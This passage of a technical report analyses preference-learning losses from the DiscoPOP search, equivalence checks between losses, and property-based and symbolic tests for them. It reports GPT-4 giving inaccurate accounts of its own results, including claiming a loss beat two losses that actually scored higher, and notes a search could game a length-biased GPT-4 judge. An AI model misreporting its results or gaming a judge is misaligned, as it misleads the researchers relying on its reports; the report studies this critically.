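where |y| is the number of tokens. With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, and a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens shorter starts with 0.73. The sign is easy to get wrong. The table of losses that Yuan and colleagues give has a minus in front of the length term, which for a positive α would put more weight on pairs with a longer chosen response. A test can catch this by lengthening the chosen response while holding the log-probabilities fixed, which should lower the weight.

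With the correction, win rates were up to about 20 percentage points higher on dialogue and 15 on summaries than those of ordinary DPO models with the same average answer length. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as at the start. The corrected run improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long as ordinary DPO's.

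Some losses, such as SimPO's, average log-probabilities per token. In the example with 40 and 400 tokens, a uniform fall of 0.1 per token leaves SimPO's loss unchanged. Averaging therefore removes the reward for making every token less likely, but the loss still does not penalize this. Yuan and colleagues calculate that when the two responses have very different lengths, averaging makes it easier for the chosen response to become more likely and the rejected one less likely. But in their experiments, the average log-probabilities of both responses fell under SimPO.

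Averaging also does not guarantee that a model's wins depend less on length. In the AlpacaEval tests by Alfano and colleagues, correcting for length lowered SimPO's win rates by 3.7 to 6.7 points on three combinations of model and data. For DPO, the effect of the same correction ranged from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 5.1.

Using GPT-4 as a judge complicates the measurement, because it tends to prefer longer answers. Park and colleagues suspect that this bias explains DPO's early peak. The DiscoPOP search also used GPT-4's grades as its fitness score, so a candidate loss could have scored higher merely by making the answers longer. Recording the average answer length next to each score would at least make such cases visible.

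## New losses that are old ones rewritten

A candidate loss can pass every check described so far because it is DPO in different notation. GPT-4 proposed exactly such a loss during the DiscoPOP search, and then explained its score by an idea that had changed nothing. (Unless the text credits a source, the calculations in this section are this report's own.)

### When two losses are the same

Two losses are equivalent if they give the same updates. Their formulas can differ in three ways without affecting this:

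| Difference | Effect on the gradient | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An added constant | None | Hölder-DPO at γ = 1 and the Savage loss |
| A positive factor | Same direction, different size | A loss and its double |
| A different hyperparameter | None, once the settings match | DPO at β = 0.05 and a loss that equals it at another β |

The constant can be anything that doesn't depend on the policy being trained, including the reference policy's log-probabilities. For the linear loss −u, the reference terms add to a constant, so training with or without a reference policy gives the same updates. In DPO, those terms are inside the logistic function and affect the weight on each pair, so removing them produces a different loss.

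The factor must multiply the whole loss and be the same for every pair. If a loss also has a fine-tuning term with coefficient α, doubling only the preference term is the same as halving α and doubling the whole loss.

Under plain gradient descent, multiplying a loss by 10 makes every step ten times as long, just as a tenfold increase in the learning rate would. The Adam optimiser largely removes this effect. For each parameter it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and it changes the parameter by

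−η·m/(√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. (Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero.) Multiplying the loss by c multiplies both m and √v by c, so c cancels except for its effect relative to ε. That effect is usually tiny. If a gradient has an overall norm of 1, spread evenly over 7 billion parameters, each component is about 10⁻⁵, or a thousand times ε. AdamW, the version in the DiscoPOP runs, applies weight decay separately, so the factor does not change that either. Gradient clipping is an exception, because it compares the gradient's norm with a fixed threshold before Adam rescales anything.

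GPT-4's "decaying weights" loss is an example of the cancellation. With two pairs per processor, its code gives them weights of 0.47 and 0.53. The trainer then averages over the pairs, which halves the total. This would have halved the effective learning rate under plain gradient descent, but with AdamW the only effect is that one pair counts slightly more than the other.

### Two automatic detectors

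*AutoLoss-Zero* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2021) evolves losses for computer vision from basic operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms. The search produces many formulas that look different but have the same effect on training. To detect them, the system runs five training samples through an untrained network and computes the norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the prediction for each sample. If two losses agree on all five norms to two significant digits, the system treats them as equivalent and reuses the earlier score.

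Comparing norms ignores sign, so a loss L and its negative −L count as duplicates, even though one trains the model towards the right answer and the other away from it. AutoLoss-Zero is partly protected because an earlier test rejects losses that don't improve the target metric when minimised. A search that used the norm comparison without that test could give a loss with a flipped sign the score of the correct one.

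The choice of samples creates another problem for preference losses. Before training, every margin is zero, so all five samples would give the same norm. The hinge and exponential losses both have a slope of −β at zero margin, so the comparison would treat them as the same loss, although they weight badly misranked pairs very differently.

The comparison also misses some duplicates, such as L and 2L, which have different norms. A better version would sample margins from a wide range and divide one loss's signed slope by the other's. If the ratio is the same positive number everywhere, the losses differ only by a constant factor and perhaps an added constant. Repeating the test with several values of β for one loss would also find duplicates that differ in β. A relative tolerance works better than rounding, which separates 0.02449 from 0.02451 although they differ by less than 0.1%.

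EvoMAL, the system in Raymond's *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), compares the formulas themselves. It stores each loss as a tree of operations, together with its score. If a new tree has the same operations in the same arrangement as a stored one, EvoMAL skips training and copies the score. It also uses AutoLoss-Zero's gradient comparison, mainly to catch near-duplicates that appear late in a search.

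Matching trees never merges two different formulas, but it misses many duplicates. For a label y and a prediction p, (y − p)² and (p − y)² are different trees. Simplifying both formulas first would catch this pair, but a simplifier that only reorders and cancels terms can miss harder identities. The DPO loss log(1 + e^(−u)) equals log(1 + e^u) − u, but a program can verify this only if it rewrites u as log(e^u) and combines the logarithms. Likewise, the sigmoid loss σ(−u) equals ½ − ½·tanh(u/2). EvoMAL's list of operations includes tanh but not the logistic function, so it could rediscover the sigmoid loss in a form that few readers would recognise.

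### DPO with half the β

GPT-4's "temperature-scaled" loss divides the margin by 2 before multiplying it by β:

−log σ(β·ρ/2).

This is DPO with β halved, from 0.05 to 0.025. It scored 7.869, compared with 7.888 for DPO. GPT-4 wrote that the scaling "seemed to have a positive impact", since the previous candidate had scored 7.841, and suggested that better-calibrated probabilities might be the reason. It then extended the idea in the faulty label-smoothed loss.

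The formula works against the purpose GPT-4 gave for it, which was to prevent overconfidence. Developers normally apply temperature scaling after training, when the model is fixed and dividing its outputs by 2 makes its probabilities less extreme. If the division is part of the training loss, training can cancel it by doubling the margins. When 80% of raters prefer a response, the DPO loss is smallest at u = 1.39, which corresponds to a margin of 28 at β = 0.05 and 55 at the halved value, β = 0.025. The scaled loss therefore allows the policy to move further from the reference policy.

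The change may have had little effect in a run of about 110 updates. The scaled loss starts with half of DPO's slope, but AdamW cancels that factor. When the margin reaches 10, the weight on a pair has fallen to 76% of its starting value with DPO and 88% with the scaled loss.

When a search holds β fixed, this kind of tuning can look like a new loss. If the scaled loss had scored well above DPO, the result would have meant only that 0.025 was a better β for that dataset. A fair comparison therefore tunes β separately for each loss.

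### A margin too small to matter

The fixed margin of 0.1 in GPT-4's "logistic margin" loss moves u by only 0.005, so the weight on a pair changes from σ(−u) to σ(−u + 0.005). The ratio of the new weight to the old is

(1 + e^u)/(1 + e^(u − 0.005)).

This ratio is 1.0025 at u = 0 and never exceeds e^0.005, or about 1.005, so the gradient on any pair differs from DPO's by at most 0.5%. The training runs used bfloat16, a number format whose neighbouring values are already 0.4% to 0.8% apart.

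The loss nevertheless scored 7.709, 0.18 below DPO. The margin is unlikely to explain so large a gap, which more likely reflects noise in the scores. GPT-4 treated the score as evidence about margins and proposed an adaptive margin next. It also wrote that the loss had "outperformed the hinge and ipo losses", although both had scored higher.

### A loss that turns into DPO

Two losses can also be equivalent over only part of the range. DBAQL, for example, blends logistic and exponential losses, but the blend becomes almost purely logistic when the two margins on a processor are far apart. If they differ by more than 5, their variance is above 12.5 and the logistic part has over 99.999% of the weight. DBAQL's code divides the margin by 0.9, so when the margins are this far apart but still ordinary in size, DBAQL is practically DPO with a β of 0.056 instead of 0.05.

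A comparison at the start of training, when the exponential part has half the weight, would miss this. Recording the range over which a candidate matches a known loss would be more informative than a yes-or-no answer. For DBAQL, any advantage over DPO would have to come from the first updates, from pairs whose margins are close together, or from the slightly higher β.

### Analytic-variance scaling in POISE

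The best-documented rewriting outside preference losses comes from POISE. Its AV-GRPO algorithm introduced "analytic-variance scaling", which divides each advantage by

√(mean of R² − μ²),

where R stands for the rewards in a group and μ for their mean. Xia and colleagues present this as a way to give rarer successes stronger updates. But expanding the ordinary variance gives

mean of (R − μ)² = mean of R² − 2μ·(mean of R) + μ² = mean of R² − μ².

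The new scale is therefore the standard deviation that GRPO already divides by. The identity holds for any rewards, so it does not depend on their being 0 or 1. GRPO also already favours rare successes, as this table for groups of eight shows:

| Correct answers | Standard deviation | Advantage of each correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

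GRPO and AV-GRPO differ only in how they prevent division by zero. GRPO adds a small constant under the square root, while AV-GRPO replaces any standard deviation below a floor with the floor. With binary rewards and groups of eight, the smallest non-zero standard deviation is 0.33, so a floor below that never affects a group with both right and wrong answers. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every numerator is zero, so the floor has no effect there either. Xia and colleagues do not publish the floor's value, but a floor above 0.33 would work against the stated purpose. At 0.4, for example, the advantage of a single correct answer would fall from 2.65 to 2.19.

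The two formulas can still behave differently in code. When all the rewards are equal, rounding can make the mean of R² slightly smaller than μ², so the square root of their difference is NaN. GRPO's version avoids this because it averages squared deviations from the mean, which are never negative.

AV-GRPO's scaling was new only relative to its parent, BN-GRPO, which divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch and scored 44.2. AV-GRPO went back to dividing by the group's own standard deviation and scored 50.9. This change may well have helped compared with BN-GRPO, but it cannot explain the gain of 3.1 over GRPO, which scored 47.8 and already used the same scaling.

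AV-GRPO also had a stricter format penalty and a lower entropy coefficient, which reduces the reward for varied output. Xia and colleagues attribute its gain to several coordinated changes rather than one substitution. But the identity implies that the named mechanism adds essentially nothing to GRPO, so the gain must come from the other changes or from chance.

The gain may well be due to chance, because it depends on few problems. AV-GRPO solved 17 of 30 problems on one year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination and 11 of 30 on the next year's, while GRPO solved 15 and 8. Those five extra problems add 3.3 points to the weighted score, and the other four benchmarks together subtract about 0.3.

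VM-AV-GRPO changes the scale by smoothing the success rate. With both smoothing constants at 1, a single correct answer among eight valid ones gets an advantage of 2.0, less than under GRPO. The higher score of 52.5 therefore only weakly supports the idea that rare successes need more amplification.

A test that gave random rewards to both GRPO and AV-GRPO and compared their advantages would have caught the duplication at once.

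### Preference losses as logical formulas

In *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024) offer a more systematic way to recognise related losses. They set aside the function f, β, length normalisation and any fine-tuning term, and write the rest as the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. They then translate each probability into a statement such as "the model accepts the chosen response", a product into "and", 1 − P into "not", and a sum into "or".

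| Loss | Ratio inside the logarithm | Losses with the same ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | P(y_w)/P(y_l) | The original SLiC, with a hinge |
| ORPO | P(y_w)(1 − P(y_l)) / [P(y_l)(1 − P(y_w))] | None of the others here |
| DPO | P(y_w)P_ref(y_l) / [P(y_l)P_ref(y_w)] | IPO, with a square; SimPO, with an invented reference policy |

CPO and ORPO share the central rule that if the model accepts the rejected response, it must also accept the chosen one. CPO applies this rule to cases where the model accepts at least one of the two responses, while ORPO applies it only to cases where the model accepts exactly one.

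SimPO has no reference policy, but it subtracts a constant γ from the log-ratio. Richardson and colleagues treat γ as the log-ratio of an invented reference policy that makes the chosen response e^γ times as likely as the rejected one. The same method works for GPT-4's logistic margin, which is DPO with a reference policy that favours every chosen response by an extra 10.5%.

This notation makes some duplicates easy to find. DPO involves four probabilities, so its truth table has 16 rows, and each row can count towards the top of the ratio, the bottom, both or neither. That gives 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, possible tables. Two losses with the same table, f, β and treatment of length are identical, however different their code looks. Losses with different tables can also be identical, because multiplying the top and bottom of a ratio by the same probability changes the table but not the ratio.

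Two losses can share a formula and still give different updates. DPO, LRML and the faulty label-smoothed loss all have the same formula and differ only in f. Losses with different formulas can also train almost identically. If P is the probability of a whole response, such as e^(−60), then 1 − P is practically 1 and ORPO's ratio equals CPO's. But ORPO uses a per-token average. With averages of 0.4 for the chosen response and 0.3 for the rejected one, its ratio is 1.56 and CPO's would be 1.33. The difference between the two losses therefore depends on length normalisation, which the formulas leave out.

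The notation can also generate losses that are not rewritten versions of old ones. Richardson and colleagues varied CPO's formula and tested four of the resulting losses by training a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on each. Against a model trained with CPO, the best of the four won 52.0% of comparisons, and the others won between 46.0% and 48.9%. The ranking also depended on the test questions. One loss won 57.9% of comparisons on one subset and 34.7% on another.

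## Writing the checks as symbolic and randomised tests

Feeding random rewards to GRPO and AV-GRPO is a small example of a general method, in which someone states a rule and a program looks for an input that breaks it. Most of the checks described so far fit this pattern. The methods for running them differ in how much a pass establishes. (Unless the text credits a source, the calculations in this section are this report's own.)

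| Method | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and finiteness test | The code returns ordinary numbers on a few inputs | The direction of training |
| Automatic gradient against finite differences | The gradient matches the loss near those inputs | A wrong loss with a correct gradient |
| Property-based test | Hundreds of generated inputs contain no counterexample | Narrow ranges that the generator rarely reaches |
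| Computer algebra | An identity or exact condition for all parameter values | Floating-point errors |
| Interval arithmetic or a solver | A bound at every point of a stated range | Everything outside that range |
| Formal proof | A theorem about a whole family of losses | Any difference between the theorem and the code |

### From finite differences to proofs

A finite-difference test nudges an input, measures how the loss changes, and compares the result with the gradient from automatic differentiation. The tests for scikit-learn, a popular Python library, in Debian's copy of version 1.4.2 use four nearby points:

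slope ≈ [−f(x + 2h) + 8f(x + h) − 8f(x − h) + f(x − 2h)]/(12h), with h = 10⁻⁶.

In 64-bit arithmetic, rounding changes the gradient estimate by about 10⁻¹⁰ for a loss near 0.7. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error can reach several hundredths, which is larger in magnitude than DPO's starting slope of −0.025. A developer should therefore compare gradients in 64 bits but check for overflow at the precision used in training, because LRML returns NaN below u = −88.7 in 32 bits and only below about −710 in 64 bits.

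Property-based testing also automates the choice of inputs. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe its parts in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*. A generator draws valid inputs and an oracle decides whether each output is acceptable. After a failure, the library shrinks the input to a simpler one that still fails. Libraries for this include QuickCheck for Haskell and Hypothesis for Python. Hypothesis runs each test on 100 inputs by default.

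Three kinds of oracle suit loss functions well. A contract oracle checks one output against a condition, such as a negative starting slope. A differential oracle compares two implementations of the same loss, such as its code and its published formula. A metamorphic oracle compares two runs whose inputs differ in a known way, such as a batch and the same batch reordered.

What such a test can find depends on the inputs its generator draws. LRML's slope has the wrong sign only for u between −0.119 and 0.072. If the generator draws u uniformly from −1,000 to 1,000, there is about a 1% chance that any of 100 inputs falls in that interval. If it draws margins from −10 to 10 at β = 0.05, at least one input is practically certain to fall there, but none comes near the values that cause the overflow. A useful test needs both ranges, plus hand-picked points such as zero and the values on either side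 of every threshold in the code.

Computer algebra replaces samples with exact expressions. For LRML, it shows that the starting slope is negative only when τ is above (1 − log 2)/3, which is the exact value of the earlier limit. Branches and batch statistics make the algebra harder. PADLL's comparison splits the loss into two formulas, and DBAQL's variance has to be written out for a particular batch size. The algebra also assumes exact numbers, so it does not reveal LRML's failure at u = −100, where the code returns NaN.

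Interval arithmetic can prove a bound over a whole range by calculating with ranges instead of numbers. Suppose the aim is to prove that LRML's slope is negative from u = 0.1 to u = 0.5. Write s for σ(20u), the weight on the exponential part when τ = 0.05, and L(u) for the logistic loss. The slope in u is

20·s(1 − s)·[e^(−u) − L(u)] − (1 − s)·σ(−u) − s·e^(−u).

Over the whole range, the first term is at most 1.03 and the last at most −0.53, so the slope is at most about +0.49. This bound is too loose to show that the slope is negative, because the two terms reach their maximums at different values of u. Splitting the range at 0.2 gives upper bounds of −0.011 and −0.47 on the two pieces, so the slope is negative throughout. A computer can keep splitting the range until the upper bound is negative on every piece or it finds a value of u where the slope is not negative.

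SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers automate this kind of search. The developer enters the opposite of the claim, for example that the slope is zero or more at some u in the range, and the solver either finds such a u or proves that none exists. If the formula contains exponentials, solvers usually work to a small tolerance, so a reported counterexample may only come close to violating the claim.

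A proof can cover losses that nobody has written yet. Take any smooth loss f that has a floor and a negative slope at every margin, and let a fraction η above one half of raters prefer response A. With C(u) as the average loss at a scaled margin u in A's favour,

C(−u) − C(u) = (2η − 1)·[f(−u) − f(u)].

For positive u, both factors on the right are positive, so every point on the wrong side has a higher average loss than its mirror image. C is also decreasing at zero, where its slope is (2η − 1)·f′(0). The lowest average loss is therefore on A's side, so every loss of this kind is calibrated, convex or not. A proof checker such as Lean can verify each step of this argument, but it cannot verify that a candidate's code matches the f in the theorem.

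### A test suite for a preference loss

The suite below combines several of these methods. Its inputs are the four log-probabilities that GPT-4's code received, where p stands for the policy, r for the reference policy, w for the chosen response and l for the rejected response.

```
loss(pw, pl, rw, rl, β)   one value per pair
at(u, β)                  a pair with scaled margin u:
                          m = u/β,  base = −1 − |m|/2
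                          rw = rl = base,  pw = base + m/2,  pl = base − m/2
slope                     (gradient in pw − gradient in pl) / 2

1 GRADIENTS   on 16 random pairs:
              both gradients exist, and neither is zero on every pair
2 START       on 100 random pairs with pw = rw and pl = rl:
              slope < 0
3 MINIMISER   for η = 0.6, 0.8, 0.95:
              C(u) = η·loss(at(u, β)) + (1 − η)·loss(same pair, responses swapped)
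              lowest C for 0 < u ≤ 20  is below  lowest C for −20 ≤ u ≤ 0
4 FINITE      for u = −1000, −100, −10, 0, 10, 100, 1000, in 32 bits:
              loss and both gradients are finite
5 BATCH       for n = 1, 2, 7, 16 random pairs:
              the output has n values
              shuffling the pairs only shuffles the values
              each pair has the same value alone as in the batch
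6 SCALE       for u = −2, −0.1, 0.1, 2:
              loss(at(u, β)) / loss(at(0, β)) is the same for β = 0.01, 0.05, 1
```

The gradient test differentiates with respect to the two log-probabilities, not the model's parameters, so that it catches a preference loss that ignores the rejected response. A survival-analysis test on an R Project server (2026) requires only that at least one parameter has a gradient. That test would miss this fault, because the same parameters produce both log-probabilities.

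The start test needs random reference values because GPT-4's adaptive-margin loss has zero gradient only on pairs where the reference policy already favours the chosen response. The batch test includes a batch of one pair because DBAQL and AQFL return NaN at that size. A Hypothesis test for Caffe2, an older deep-learning library, also covers a batch of one, since it draws batch sizes from 1 to 8 (copy on Gemfury).

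The scale test divides by the loss at zero so that a constant factor does not count as a change of shape. Without the division, the IPO code from the DiscoPOP search would fail the test, because its loss at a fixed u is proportional to 1/β².

The table shows results for three versions of LRML at β = 0.05. The last version combines the two repairs described earlier, dividing the logistic part by log 2 and calculating the exponential part with logarithms.

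| Test | GPT-4's code | Lu and colleagues' version with τ | Version with both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Start | Fail, slope +0.039 | Fail, slope +0.039 | Pass, slope −0.043 |
| Minimiser | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Finite | Fail, NaN at −100 and −1,000 | Fail, same points | Pass |
| Batch | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Scale | Fail | Pass | Pass |

At u = 0.1, GPT-4's code gives scale ratios of 1.07, 1.03 and 0.92 for the three values of β. The version with both repairs has a negative slope at every margin, so the proof above also applies to it and shows that the minimiser test's result holds beyond the grid.

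Different failures can call for different responses. The NaN comes from a coding error that one line fixes. The plain exponential loss also fails the finiteness test at u = −100, but because e^100 is too large for a 32-bit number, so only changing the loss would help. The starting slope is part of LRML's design, and LRML did well despite it, so a search might reasonably record that failure and train with the loss anyway.

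### What the DiscoPOP unit test caught

The log that Lu and colleagues published contains four rejections. Three losses failed because of their output shape: the first label-smoothed loss, a revised triplet loss and the first reinforced-margin loss. In each case, the last line of GPT-4's code averaged over the batch, but the test required one value per pair.

That average would have done no harm by itself, since the trainer averages the values anyway, but the error message led GPT-4 to change the mathematics along with the shape. This ruined the label-smoothed loss, as described earlier, but it helped the reinforced-margin loss. The first version of that loss set negative values to zero before applying the logistic function, which left the rejected response with no gradient at the start of training, and GPT-4 removed that step in the rewrite.

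The fourth rejection concerned the original triplet loss, which GPT-4 borrowed from methods for learning embeddings. It compares the policy's log-probability for the chosen response with the two reference values:

max(0, −log σ(β(pw − rw)) + log σ(β(pw − rl)) + 0.1).

The policy's log-probability for the rejected response, pl, does not appear. PyTorch returns None as the gradient of an input that plays no part in a calculation, and the error was that `isnan` had received None. The unit test probably checked for NaN in the gradient of each policy input and got None for pl, although the error message does not name the input. If so, the test checked gradients as well as losses.

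The triplet loss had a second fault that this test would not have caught. At the start, pw equals rw, and the slope in pw is

β·[σ(β(rl − rw)) − ½].

The slope is negative, as it should be, when the reference policy favours the chosen response. When the reference policy favours the rejected response by less than 3.8, the slope is positive and training makes the chosen response less likely. Beyond 3.8, the loss is zero and the pair has no gradient. At the start of training, the loss therefore pushes in the right direction only on pairs the reference policy already ranks correctly.

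GPT-4 took the message for a programming problem and said it would add checks "to prevent any NoneType issues". Its revised triplet loss subtracts (pw − rl) from (pw − rw), so pw cancels and leaves

−log σ(β·max(0, rl − rw + 0.1)).

This formula does not depend on the policy, so training with it could change the model only through weight decay, and the model would have scored roughly the same as one with no preference training. The test rejected it only because of the average on its last line.

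If GPT-4 had fixed only the shape, the missing gradient for pl would probably have caused another rejection. But pw enters the calculation before it cancels, so its gradient is a valid zero rather than None. A loss in which both inputs cancelled this way could pass every check shown in the log, so the suite above requires gradients that are not zero on every pair. A message such as "the loss does not depend on the rejected response" would also have made it clearer to GPT-4 what to change.

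### Screening by the metric

AutoLoss-Zero, the computer-vision search of Li and colleagues, needs a much stricter filter because it builds losses from random combinations of operators. Most of the resulting networks do no better than guessing. Its rejection test checks directly whether minimising a loss improves the metric that the developers care about:

1. It passes five training examples through an untrained network and records the predictions.
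2. It adjusts those predictions to minimise the candidate loss, without touching the network's parameters.
3. It measures how much the metric has risen, averaged over the five examples.
4. It rejects the loss if the rise is below a threshold.

Because the optimiser never has to run the network, one GPU can screen 500 to 1,000 losses a minute. Li and colleagues measured how many losses the search could explore in 48 hours on an object-detection task as they added filters:

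| Filters | Losses explored |
|---|---|
| None | About 300 |
| Rejection test | About 210,000 |
| Also the gradient-equivalence check | About 320,000 |
| Also stopping training if the loss is NaN or infinite within 20 steps | About 1.5 million |

Most of the 1.5 million "explored" losses were rejected. If 48 hours is enough for about 300 training runs without filters, at most about 300 losses can have had a full run. The filters made it possible to search a space in which good losses are extremely rare. Without the rejection test, the object-detection search found no loss with a score above zero in a reasonable time. On semantic segmentation, where the system had to find one loss instead of four, plain evolution also succeeded, but more slowly.

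A search with GPT-4 has far less to gain, because most of its proposals are variations on losses that already work.

The same test can easily be adapted to preference losses by replacing the predictions with margins and using the share of positive margins as the metric. Suppose the margins start at random values between −10 and 10, with β = 0.05. Gradient descent on the DPO loss eventually makes all of them positive. On LRML, every margin that starts below 1.4 ends at the local minimum at −2.4. Margins that start between 0 and 1.4, about 7% of the total, go from right to wrong, and none go from wrong to right. The metric falls, so LRML fails the test. This result depends on the optimiser as well as the loss. If the optimiser searched for the global minimum instead, every margin would become large and positive, and LRML would pass.

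A filter can also use knowledge of the task. *AutoLoss-Zero* compares its results with those of CSE-Autoloss, the system in *Loss Function Discovery for Object Detection via Convergence-Simulation Driven Search* (2021), which screens candidates on their mathematical properties and on how well they optimise. According to Li and colleagues, CSE-Autoloss has a filter that works only for object detection and starts its search from good hand-written losses. On COCO, a standard image benchmark, its loss reached a mean average precision of 38.5, compared with 38.0 for AutoLoss-Zero on the same parts of the network and 37.3 for the usual losses. Starting from random formulas with a general filter therefore lowered the score by about half a point.

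### Losses that are valid by construction

A search can avoid some tests by making invalid losses impossible to write. Every operator in AutoLoss-Zero preserves the shape of its input, so the search cannot produce the shape errors that GPT-4 made. The logarithm and square root act on |x| + 10⁻¹², which keeps them finite at zero, and then restore the sign. The exponential has no such protection, which may partly explain why stopping at NaN or infinite values still saved so much time.

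*Discovered Policy Optimisation*, which Chris Lu and others published in 2022, two years before DiscoPOP, builds in a stronger guarantee. It concerns reinforcement learning. (Its initials are also DPO, but it has nothing to do with direct preference optimization.) Let r be the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, and A the action's advantage. Each update maximises the average of

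r·A − f(r, A),

where f, the drift function, penalises moving away from the old policy. The theory of mirror learning requires that f is never negative, and that at r = 1 both its value and its slope in r are zero. If each update maximises this objective exactly, the policy never gets worse and converges to an optimal one.

PPO's clipping rule satisfies these conditions. With the usual limit of 0.2 and an advantage of 2, its drift is zero up to r = 1.2 and then grows as 2(r − 1.2). At r = 1.5 the drift is 0.6, so the objective is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. The objective is also 2.4 at r = 1.2, and raising r past that point doesn't increase it.

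The 2022 search represented f as a small neural network whose output is exactly zero at r = 1. It subtracted a tiny constant from the output and replaced negative results with zero. Whatever weights the search tries, the result is therefore flat at zero close to r = 1 and never negative elsewhere. The guarantee still assumes that every update finds an exact maximum, which training a network only approximates.

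A similar construction would work for preference losses. The language model could propose any smooth function h(u) instead of a loss, and the program would use −e^(h(u)) as the slope, which is negative at every margin. If the resulting loss also has a floor, the earlier proof shows that it is calibrated. The program would need to check for the floor separately, because h(u) = 0 gives the linear loss −u, which has no floor.

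This construction would prevent the faults in the label-smoothed loss and the triplet losses, but it would also exclude IPO and LRML. If a test only reports a failure, researchers can still try such losses and find out whether they work.

### When code and formula disagree

All of these methods examine one version of a loss, and a paper may contain several. Lu and colleagues print LRML's formula in the main text as two lines that should be equal. The first line has σ(u/τ) − 1 as the weight on the logistic part, where the second has 1 − σ(u/τ). A version in the appendix has the right weights but reverses the sign inside the exponential. The three versions give very different losses:

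| u | Code | Main text, first line | Appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10.0 | −10.0 | 10.0 |
| −2 | 2.13 | −2.13 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 7.39 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 22,026 |

As written, the first line has no lower bound and falls steadily as the margin becomes more negative, so it rewards the model for favouring rejected responses. The appendix version penalises the model for favouring preferred responses and is smallest at a margin of about −2. A developer who implemented either formula would train the model in the wrong direction, although the code used in the search had neither error.

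The first line agrees with the code at large positive margins, and the appendix version agrees with the code at zero and at large negative margins. Testing only positive or only negative margins could therefore miss one of the errors, but testing a few random margins of each sign would expose both.

PADLL has a smaller mismatch. Its code multiplies the loss by 1 − 0.5 when the margin is negative, but two lines of the appendix have τ in place of 0.5. The paper sets τ to 0.05 for the other losses. A reader who used that value would multiply the DPO loss by 0.855 on negative margins instead of 0.45, which would remove most of the difference between PADLL and DPO.

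Publishing the code shows which version of a loss produced the results. The model card from Sakana AI, which supported two of the researchers, defines LRML by its Python function. But code can also have faults, such as the missing β in LRML, so a search should keep both the formula and the code and run the same tests on each. The scikit-learn test suite similarly compares the library's logistic loss, which uses labels of 0 and 1, with a textbook formula that uses −1 and 1.

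### Penalties with the wrong gradient

A loss can have the right value on average and still give the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this problem in the KL penalty that holds a policy near the reference policy in reinforcement learning. Nobody can sum over every possible response, so programs estimate the penalty from responses that the policy has written. With t = π(y)/π_ref(y), three estimates are common:

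- plain: log t
- variance-reduced: log t + 1/t − 1
- squared: ½(log t)²

The first two are correct on average, but differentiating them does not give the gradient of the penalty. Changing the policy also changes which responses it produces, and automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed. For the plain estimate, this leaves only the average of ∇log π(y), which is zero.

A policy with two responses is small enough to calculate everything exactly. Suppose it gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 where the reference policy gives one half each, and a single parameter, the log-odds, controls the policy:

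| | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 0.193 | 0.222 |
| Plain estimate | 0.193 | 0 |
| Variance-reduced estimate | 0.193 | 0.300 |
| Squared estimate | 0.172 | 0.222 |

The squared estimate has the wrong value but the right gradient. The variance-reduced estimate gives the gradient of a different penalty, the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. Both penalties are smallest at the reference policy, but they lead to different results when a reward is added. For example, if the first response earns a reward of 1, the second earns 0, and β = 0.1, the second response ends up with a probability of 0.005% under the intended penalty and 4.8% under the swapped one, about a thousand times as much.

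In small experiments by Tang and Munos, the policy drifted further from its target with the plain estimate, because the updates were only noise. They found such implementations in two open-source training libraries and in the pseudocode for GRPO, so a search that starts from GRPO may have the same problem. They also note that even a correct gradient for each token is incomplete, because each token affects the ones that follow.

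Comparing automatic gradients with finite differences would not expose this error if both used the same sampled responses, because both would ignore the same effect. The test has to use a policy with only a few possible responses, compute the exact penalty by summing over all of them, and differentiate that sum. For longer text, *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives an unbiased gradient estimator that could serve as a reference.

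### Tests that cannot fail, and tests that models write

Test code has bugs too. In Debian's copy of scikit-learn, one test checks whether a fitted constant matches the minimum found by an optimiser. For losses with a single output, the last two comparisons lack `assert`, so Python evaluates them and discards the results, and the test passes whether or not the minimum is right.

BioExcel's *Coverage for biobb_pytorch/test/unitests/test_mdae/test_loss_functions.py* contains another example. Its check for NaN is inside a block that turns any error into a skipped test, so a NaN loss would appear in the results as a skip, with a message about tensor shapes.

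Running a new test suite on losses with known faults shows whether it catches them. GPT-4's second label-smoothed loss should fail the start and minimiser tests, the revised triplet loss should fail the gradient test, and DBAQL should fail the batch test. If any of these losses passes a test it should fail, the suite is faulty.

Language models can write much of this test code. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent read 100 popular Python packages, infer properties from the code and documentation, and test them with Hypothesis. On manual review, 56% of its bug reports were valid. Among the 21 reports that scored highest on a ranking rubric, 86% were valid. The bugs included numerical precision errors.

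Naziri and colleagues tried the same agent with newer models on ten programs, including PyTorch and JAX. They filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated reports by other people. By October 2026, maintainers had confirmed 65 of the other 136, fixed 23 and rejected 3.

In 78% of the tests, the property came from the program's documentation. A candidate loss's only documentation is the description the language model has just written. GPT-4's output never included the claim that LRML starts with a negative slope, so an agent told to test only properties claimed in the code would have had no reason to check the slope. If the model has misunderstood the technique, as with the triplet loss, its tests may repeat the mistake.

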